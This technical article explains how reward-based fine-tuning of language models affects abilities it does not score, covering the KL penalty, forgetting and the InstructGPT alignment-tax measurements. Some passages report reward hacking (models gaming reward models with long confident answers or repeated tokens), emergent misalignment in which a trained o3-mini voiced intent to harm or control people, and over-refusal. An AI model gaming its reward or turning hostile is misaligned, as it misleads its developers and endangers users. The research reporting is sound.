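# Side effects of reward-based fine-tuning on a language model's other abilities, and how to detect them

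## What changes when a language model is trained on a reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pre-training, it learns to predict a very large body of existing text and gains most of its abilities, such as grammar, factual knowledge, translation and programming. Much of the later training is reward-based fine-tuning, in which the model produces responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually covers a small part of what the model could already do. The other abilities can improve, stay the same or get worse, and developers can't tell which from the score.

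### From predicting text to earning a score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Pre-training searches for the parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, that make real text as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard loss, the negative log-likelihood:

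$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the collection of training texts, $x$ for one text from it, $T$ for the length of that text, $x_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Every token of every text counts, so any ability that helps predict some of the texts lowers the loss a little.

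Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Each training item is a prompt $x$ with an example response $y$, and training raises the probability of $y$ given $x$. It helps to think of the model as a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt.

Reward-based fine-tuning needs no example responses. The trainer takes a prompt, samples responses from the model as it currently is (on-policy data), and gives each one a score $r(x,y)$. The training then maximises

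$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

or, what comes to the same thing, minimises the loss $-J(\theta)$. $D$ is now a set of prompts. The inner average runs over the model's own responses, so the first term is simply the score that the model earns on average. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the starting model, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength. KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it gets its own explanation below.

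Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each right response gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. The update raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its weight. This weight, the score minus the expected score for that prompt, is called the response's advantage. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

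In practice, most reward-based training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates advantages using a second network that predicts the reward. It also clips the objective to remove the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value on a single batch of responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the second network. GRPO instead compares each response's score with those of the other responses to the same prompt, as in the example above, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores.

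### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is a prediction of what people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that made the method famous, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team applied SFT to GPT-3 with these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The difference between the numbers for two responses to the same prompt represents the log odds that a contractor prefers the first to the second. Finally, the team used PPO to train the SFT model on 31,000 prompts to write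 responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward of this kind is a rough estimate of which response people prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some of their labellers and tested them on those of the rest, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy.

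Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward in the usual way, as 1 if a verifier finds the model's answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run unit tests. The rest of the objective $J$ stays the same. The check is more reliable than a reward model's guess about preferences but narrower, because a correct final answer earns the full score regardless of how the model reached it or what else it wrote along the way.

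### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

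Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After fine-tuning, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. With the updated model in front and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.37. With the starting model in front it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), which is 0.51. The gap between the two directions widens as the updated model abandons B:

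| Updated model's probability of A | KL(updated ‖ starting) | KL(starting ‖ updated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

The middle column can never exceed log 2, or about 0.693, even if response B disappears altogether, while the right-hand column grows without limit as B becomes rarer. They differ because each direction averages over the responses of the model named first. When that is the updated model and it has almost stopped producing B, the average gives little weight to the response on which the two models disagree.

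The penalty in $J$ takes the updated model as its first argument, a form that practitioners call reverse KL. It is therefore large when the updated model favours responses that the starting model would almost never have given, and comparatively small when the updated model merely stops giving responses that used to be common. Reverse KL is also convenient because a trainer can estimate it without summing over every possible response, by sampling responses from the current model and averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

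With the penalty in place the objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. It is easiest to read as the odds between any two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible policy. It is the starting model with its responses reweighted by their reward. For a reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta = 1$, a right answer becomes about 2.7 times more likely relative to a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. Two responses that earn the same reward keep exactly the relative odds they had before, and a prompt on which every response earns the same reward sees no change at all. If training reached this solution on every prompt, there would be little to worry about. A real network falls short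 of it because one set of parameters serves all prompts, so an update made for one of them also alters the responses to others.

The penalty offers limited protection against that, because trainers compute it on the training prompts and it doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to anything else. Ouyang and colleagues added it for a different purpose, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* moved it from the reward into the loss, with $\beta = 0.04$. Many RLVR projects have since removed it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics. Without the penalty, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Lambert explains that projects remove it because RLVR runs are longer, their rewards are harder to exploit, and the model can explore more freely without the constraint.

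### Forgetting, and two side effects that resemble it

The target task is the one the reward scores. A non-target ability is anything the starting model could do that the reward does not score. Forgetting is a decline in a non-target ability after training, whether the ability is lost or only harder to elicit. Ouyang and colleagues saw such declines on several public benchmarks and called them an "alignment tax".

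Abilities that the reward does not target sometimes improve. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a model's score on CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, rose from 84.6% to 88.8% after GRPO training on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks. The same paper also contains a clear case of forgetting, though it came from ordinary next-token training rather than from a reward. A small model was trained first on code and then on mathematics. During the mathematics stage, the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved fell from 25.0% to 12.2%, the same level as before the code training. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.0% to 36.2% over the same stage, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the loss in programming ability.

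Reward hacking is a failure on the target task in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well with a reward model without being more helpful, and rare tokens that raise the reward model's output when the policy repeats them. He also reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains with that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Reward hacking can occur without forgetting, and vice versa, so the two need different tests. Detecting hacking takes a second, independent measure of the target task, while detecting forgetting takes tests of other abilities.

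Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated settings. Most demonstrations used supervised fine-tuning, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a reward. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. They then gave it 44 varied prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. These responses became more frequent as training went on, and the increase was larger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

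*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the bad conduct as broad but uneven across test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) predicts a good part of the unevenness from how close a test prompt lies to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper disputes the explanation of Wang and colleagues, who trace the effect to internal features that correspond to villainous characters. Under either explanation, a test with only a handful of questions far from the training data could easily miss the bad conduct.

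Rewarding good behavior can also improve a model's behavior more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty to an otherwise standard run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks than a model with the same starting point and amount of training.

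Emergent misalignment differs from forgetting in that the model may still be able to give the good answer. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, which suggests that the earlier training had not erased the better behavior. Misalignment and forgetting can also occur together. In the o3-mini runs, later checkpoints also became more incoherent, so the team had to choose checkpoints with less than 5% incoherent responses to study the misalignment separately.

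### The question for someone with two models

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models to isolate the effect of one ingredient in the training. Someone deciding whether to use an updated model usually compares it with the starting model instead, to learn what the whole update did. The starting model shows which abilities could have been lost, and both models can answer the same prompts under the same conditions. One well-measured loss is enough to show that the update did damage, but showing that it preserved general competence takes much more evidence, because that means ruling out losses in abilities that no test covered and losses too small for the tests to detect.

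## How a reward on one task changes behaviour on others

Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and the model's translations get worse. The training included no translations, so their quality could not affect the reward. The damage must have come from changes to the parameters, or weights, which the model uses for every prompt.

### What the reward leaves out

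During pre-training, a model that got worse at French would have a higher loss on the French text in its training data. During reward-based fine-tuning, however, the reward measures only what the scorer checks in the model's responses to the training prompts.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that RLVR puts no limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human language if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They measured drift as the KL divergence KL(human ‖ model) and compared two idealised kinds of training run. In a supervised fine-tuning run, the model's fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse from one checkpoint to the next, which puts a finite upper limit on drift. In an RLVR run, the condition is instead that the expected share of correct final answers never falls, so the reasoning can become arbitrarily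 strange as long as those answers stay correct.

This result describes what a reward allows, and the limit for supervised training could be very large. In the paper's experiments, though, RLVR produced more drift than SFT when the task required behaviour that training could not simply draw out of the starting model. Separate RLVR runs with the same starting model and data also developed different linguistic habits.

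Other unscored traits change because they tend to accompany a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a population's average trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers use bullet points but only 40% of the wrong ones do. If training eliminates the wrong answers and changes nothing else, the share with bullet points rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward ignores formatting. Soubki and colleagues report that their estimates closely tracked trait changes in models they trained with GRPO.

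### How an update reaches other prompts

Take a single update that reinforces response $y$ to prompt $x$. It moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that raises this log probability fastest. The size of the step depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the response's advantage $A$. If the step is small, its effect on any other response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ is approximately

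$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. If the sum is positive, reinforcing $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely. If it is negative, $y'$ becomes less likely, and if it is zero, its probability does not change. The formula has no term for whether $y'$ is a good answer to $x'$.

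Swapping the two prompts does not change the dot product, so a step on translation would disturb mathematics as much as an equal step on mathematics would disturb translation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, proves this kind of symmetry for a single step. It also cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

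A small shift matters more when it falls early in a response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a similar analysis to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The paper examines only the first token, because earlier work found that this token largely determines how the model handles safety in the rest of the response.

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derived how reinforcement learning on one text changes the probability of each token after another, and split this effect into two parts. One part depends on the features, which are the numbers the network computes from the text so far and its last layer converts into token probabilities. When two texts have similar features, rewarding a token after one of them also raises that token after the other. Tomihari proved that if no two texts have features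 that point in opposing directions, this part of the update raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context.

That condition looks realistic. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between features from different samples, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two small models, it averaged 0.61 (Pythia-2.8B, minimum 0.25) and 0.66 (Qwen2.5-3B, minimum 0.04). The other part of the update comes from changes to the features themselves, and it can distinguish between contexts much better. A model can therefore learn to use a rewarded token only where it belongs, but that learning has to overcome a general push to use the token everywhere.

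### Where the KL penalty came from

Researchers worried about this kind of damage before large language models existed. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) criticised earlier reward training for translation and dialogue for overwriting what the models had learned from data. They used KL control, a method from control theory in which an agent maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy.

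Researchers first trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules of melody, such as staying in key. A version that learned from the reward alone chose notes to which the original network gave a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as picking at random from the 38 options. Versions that also had to stay close to the original network chose notes to which it gave higher probabilities, and they still nearly eliminated the excessive repetition that had affected 63% of its notes.

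The penalty didn't prevent every side effect. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a network for writing valid, drug-like molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though the reward included that measure. The network wrote more simple, carbon-rich molecules, which scored well on the other parts of the reward.

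Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for reasons that all concern its behaviour on the training prompts. They wanted to keep the outputs varied and the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. When the model continued stories, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant, because they had asked people to judge only the style.

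Ziegler and colleagues did not plan for their summarisation models to copy, but models that went straight from pre-training to reward training copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers had told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. One explanation they offer is that the original model sometimes copied, and the reward reinforced copying because the copied summaries were accurate.

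Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explained in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why training on reward alone is so destructive. The policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie. This happens even with a perfect reward, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average.

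*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) related the KL penalty to distribution matching, in which the developer specifies a distribution of texts and trains the model to approximate it. The specification can include requirements that no score for a single text can express, such as having half of the texts mention women. The paper proved that reward training with a KL penalty also matches a distribution, which the reward and $\beta$ define implicitly.

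Both 2022 papers treat the model as a single distribution over texts, without prompts, so the penalty covers everything the model might write. The guarantee is much weaker when the penalty covers only the training prompts.

### Deriving the reward-tilted policy

Ziegler and colleagues stated the best policy under the penalty without proving it, and the distribution-matching paper supplied a proof. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective is

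$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a proper distribution:

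$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. In the Bayesian reading, the starting model is the prior belief, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^{*}$ is the updated belief.

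### A worked example with two prompts

Suppose the starting model answers the training prompts in one of two styles. It uses style A 90% of the time, which earns a reward of 0, and style B 10% of the time, which earns a reward of 1. The odds of B to A start at 1 to 9, and the reward-tilted policy multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4 and B rises to 45%, while with $\beta = 0.1$, B rises to 99.96%.

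Now take an unrelated prompt on which B is the wrong answer and starts at 5%. Neither the reward nor the penalty includes this prompt. But the two prompts share weights, so suppose that half of the shift in log-odds carries over. B then rises to 12.5% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 89% with $\beta = 0.1$. The result depends heavily on the share that carries over:

| Share of the shift that carries over | B on the unrelated prompt, β = 0.5 | B on the unrelated prompt, β = 0.1 |
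|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| A tenth | 6% | 12.5% |
| Half | 12.5% | 89% |
| All | 28% | 99.9% |

With half carried over and $\beta = 0.1$, the updated model's KL divergence from the starting model is 2.31 on the unrelated prompt and 2.30 on the training prompts, but the trainer would see only the value for the training prompts.

These values of $\beta$ are not extreme. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for summarisation, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. The 2026 recipes that Lambert lists for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no penalty. Without a penalty, the optimum in the example would be 100% for B, and how close the model gets would depend on how long training lasts. Real runs often stop well short of the optimum. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their model was still well short of it after two million sampled responses. The assumption that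 half the shift carries over is illustrative. Tomihari's similarities of about 0.6 make a large carry-over plausible, but they don't measure it directly.

### Three causes of damage

The damage in the example depends on three conditions: the objective does not constrain the model's behaviour on the unrelated prompt, training changes shared weights that also affect that behaviour, and style B is wrong for that prompt. Each condition corresponds to a possible cause of losses in real models.

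**Weak constraint off the training prompts.** If the model could treat the two prompts separately, extending the penalty to the unrelated one would hold B at 5% there without costing any reward. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this missing constraint is why reward training forgets. They proved that the loss on an old task is at most

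$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where $B$ is now the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one. The average runs over the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses to them. The usual penalty uses the new task's prompts, so it controls $\bar{D}$ only if the two sets of prompts are similar. The bound is also loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token rules out a loss of more than 10 percentage points, but at 0.01 the bound rules out nothing.

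The experiments fit this account reasonably well. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in a row, using GRPO with and without the usual penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty gave no consistent benefit at the end and always reduced how well the models learned each new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared $\beta = 0.05$ with no penalty in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The balance between gains on the target task and losses elsewhere was mostly similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

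**Interference in shared weights.** Two tasks may need the same parameters to change in different ways. Suppose that the unrelated prompt in the example must always shift half as far as the training prompts, and that the penalty now covers both equally. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best compromise gives B 94% on the training prompts and 38% on the unrelated one. The penalty now reduces the reward somewhat and still doesn't fully protect the unrelated prompt. A developer could therefore add the affected prompts to the penalty and see whether the target score falls. If it doesn't, the problem was mainly that the penalty hadn't covered those prompts.

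In a related experiment, Luo and colleagues discouraged changes to the parameters that training on earlier tasks had changed most. Average accuracy at the end of training was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Accuracy on each task immediately after training on it was almost the same, at 69.7% against 70.1%. Most of the forgetting was therefore evidently avoidable, which is evidence against a deep conflict between the tasks. Protecting a random set of parameters of the same size raised final accuracy only to 56.2%, so it mattered which parameters were protected. The model had only just learned these tasks, and abilities from pre-training may behave differently.

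If B had been the right answer to the unrelated prompt, the same shift would have raised accuracy there from 5% to 89%. Carry-over can therefore produce improvements, like the one on Chinese mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*, as well as losses. If losses occur because the model uses a rewarded style on the wrong task, the new errors should resemble the rewarded responses, and telling the model to use the old format should remove many of them. Rewarding a different format on the same problems should also harm performance on different tasks. If training has instead interfered with the underlying ability, the errors should persist whatever format the model uses.

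Repeating the training run would also help show whether a habit raises the reward. A habit that does should appear in every run, whereas changes that don't affect the reward could differ between runs, as the linguistic habits did in Sullivan and Koller's experiments.

The gap in the objective follows from its definition, and the carry-over through shared weights follows from the formula for a small update. How much each of the three causes contributes to a particular loss is still conjecture, because none of these papers measured their contributions separately. The causes can also act together, as when a style spreads through shared weights because no penalty covers the prompts where it is wrong.

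## The alignment tax: first measurements and what the term covers

These losses are usually called the "alignment tax". People used the term before anyone had measured the losses, and it first meant everything extra it takes to build an AI system that does what its developers want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, described an early version of the idea in a 2017 essay, written for the website Arbital and now on the Alignment Forum. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and computing resources, one building an advanced AI carefully and the other cutting every corner. He argued that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He reasoned largely by analogy with other kinds of engineering, such as rocketry, where most of the cost goes into making sure the rocket doesn't explode.

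Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano used it to name the gap between an AI that is competent and one that robustly tries to do what he wants, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* counts lost performance, developer time and computing power as part of the tax. It also gives Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

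In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used test scores to look for the tax. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with an assistant, which made the models more helpful and honest. Small models did worse on language and programming tests with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. Large models, with up to 52 billion parameters, scored about the same with or without it. The small models' losses can't have been forgetting, because the prompt did not change the weights and deleting it would restore the old scores.

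The next year, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to fine-tuning.

### The losses in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The reward covered responses to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, over 96% of them in English. The team then ran a range of public language tests, and reported losses on four of them:

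- SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer
- DROP, whose questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text
- a set of French sentences to translate into English

The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. "SFT" is the model trained only on example answers, "PPO" also had reward training, and "PPO-ptx" is a repaired version described below. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples (four passages for SQuAD and DROP, 15 items for the others).

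| Test and measure | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
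| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some other scores went up. On RTE, where the model must judge whether a conclusion follows from a passage, the zero-shot score rose from 56.3% for GPT-3 to 70.4% for PPO. Summarisation scores also rose slightly, although the paper reports identical figures for its two summarisation tests, so one row is probably a copying error.

The four largest zero-shot losses were all on tests where the model writes its own answer: SQuAD, translation, DROP and QuAC, a test of questions asked in conversation. On HellaSwag and RTE, the scorer only compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed options. F1 and BLEU measure a written answer's overlap with a reference text, and the team cut every answer off at the first line break, so a correct answer could lose points for its wording or layout. The correct answer to one DROP question is "25 to 44". A model that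 replies "People aged 25 to 44 were second most numerous" is right, but it gets an F1 of 50 out of 100 because only three of its nine words are in the reference. Labellers who preferred full sentences could have lowered these scores without harming the model's reading comprehension. It is unknown how much of the loss happened this way.

### Two attempts at a repair

One of the two repairs the team tested was a stronger KL penalty. On the smallest model, they raised $\beta$ from its default of 0.02 to as much as 2.0, with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The incomplete recovery would be expected if the penalty protects behaviour mainly on the prompts where the trainer computes it, which here were customers' requests.

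The other repair, PPO-ptx, put pre-training text back into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty. In the second part, $x$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pre-training data, and the objective rises when the model assigns that text a higher probability. For each small batch, the trainer computed both gradients, multiplied the pre-training one by $\gamma = 27.8$ and added the two. The run used eight pieces of pre-training text for every sampled response, or about two million pieces for 256,000 responses, which doubled the training time. With only four pieces per response, the model's loss on pre-training text often rose during training.

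PPO-ptx restored the SQuAD score to GPT-3's level with a few-shot prompt and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered about 70% of the zero-shot decline in translation. The zero-shot DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

The repair had little effect on labellers' preferences, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 75.2% for the largest PPO model and 68.9% for the largest PPO-ptx model. For the smallest model, it fell from 52.4% with PPO to 28.5% with PPO-ptx, which undid most of the improvement over GPT-3's 19.3%. The protection also weakened with more training. When the team doubled the length of the run on the smallest model, scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

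### How much of the loss came from the reward

Without examples in the prompt, the supervised stage accounted for 81% of the fall in DROP scores, from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 for the SFT model and 13.1 for PPO. With four example passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, and PPO was 7.5 points lower. The SFT model could evidently still do the task once it had seen what an answer looked like. The supervised stage accounted for a smaller share of the loss on SQuAD (32% without examples and 22% with them) and on translation (14% and 36%).

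All of these percentages have a problem, however, because the PPO models did not start from the SFT models in the table. Those SFT models went through the example answers 16 times. For PPO, the team trained separate starting models, which went through the answers only twice, with 10% pre-training text mixed in. The table has no scores for these starting models, so its SFT and PPO columns show models trained separately from GPT-3 rather than consecutive stages of training.

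I would guess from the training recipes that the gentler supervised stage did less harm than the one in the table, and that reward training therefore did more harm than the subtraction suggests. The losses on SQuAD and translation, which are large with either kind of prompt, probably came mostly from reward training. The zero-shot loss on DROP could have come from either stage. A score for the actual starting model would have shown how much harm each stage did.

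### Do larger models pay less?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported much more favorable results for large models. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models suffered what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models did better than the original ones when the prompt contained no examples, and about equally well when it did. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and warned against extrapolating from small models. They suspect the result is related to earlier findings that larger models are less prone to forgetting.

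The pattern in InstructGPT is different. These are the zero-shot losses from GPT-3 to PPO, in points, at each size:

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| DROP | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| French to English | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The largest model lost the most on the first three tests, and the same was true with few-shot prompts. Larger models started with higher scores, but on SQuAD and DROP they also lost a larger share of their original score.

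Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Bai and colleagues used seven, none of which covered translation or reading comprehension with written answers, where InstructGPT lost most. Their large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model has to supply the answer itself, and an average over the seven tests hides that exception. But both papers used HellaSwag, and on that test the large Anthropic models gained while the InstructGPT paper's largest PPO model lost 3.8 points. This may be because Bai and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, as the InstructGPT model with supervised training alone had lost 2.8 points on HellaSwag.

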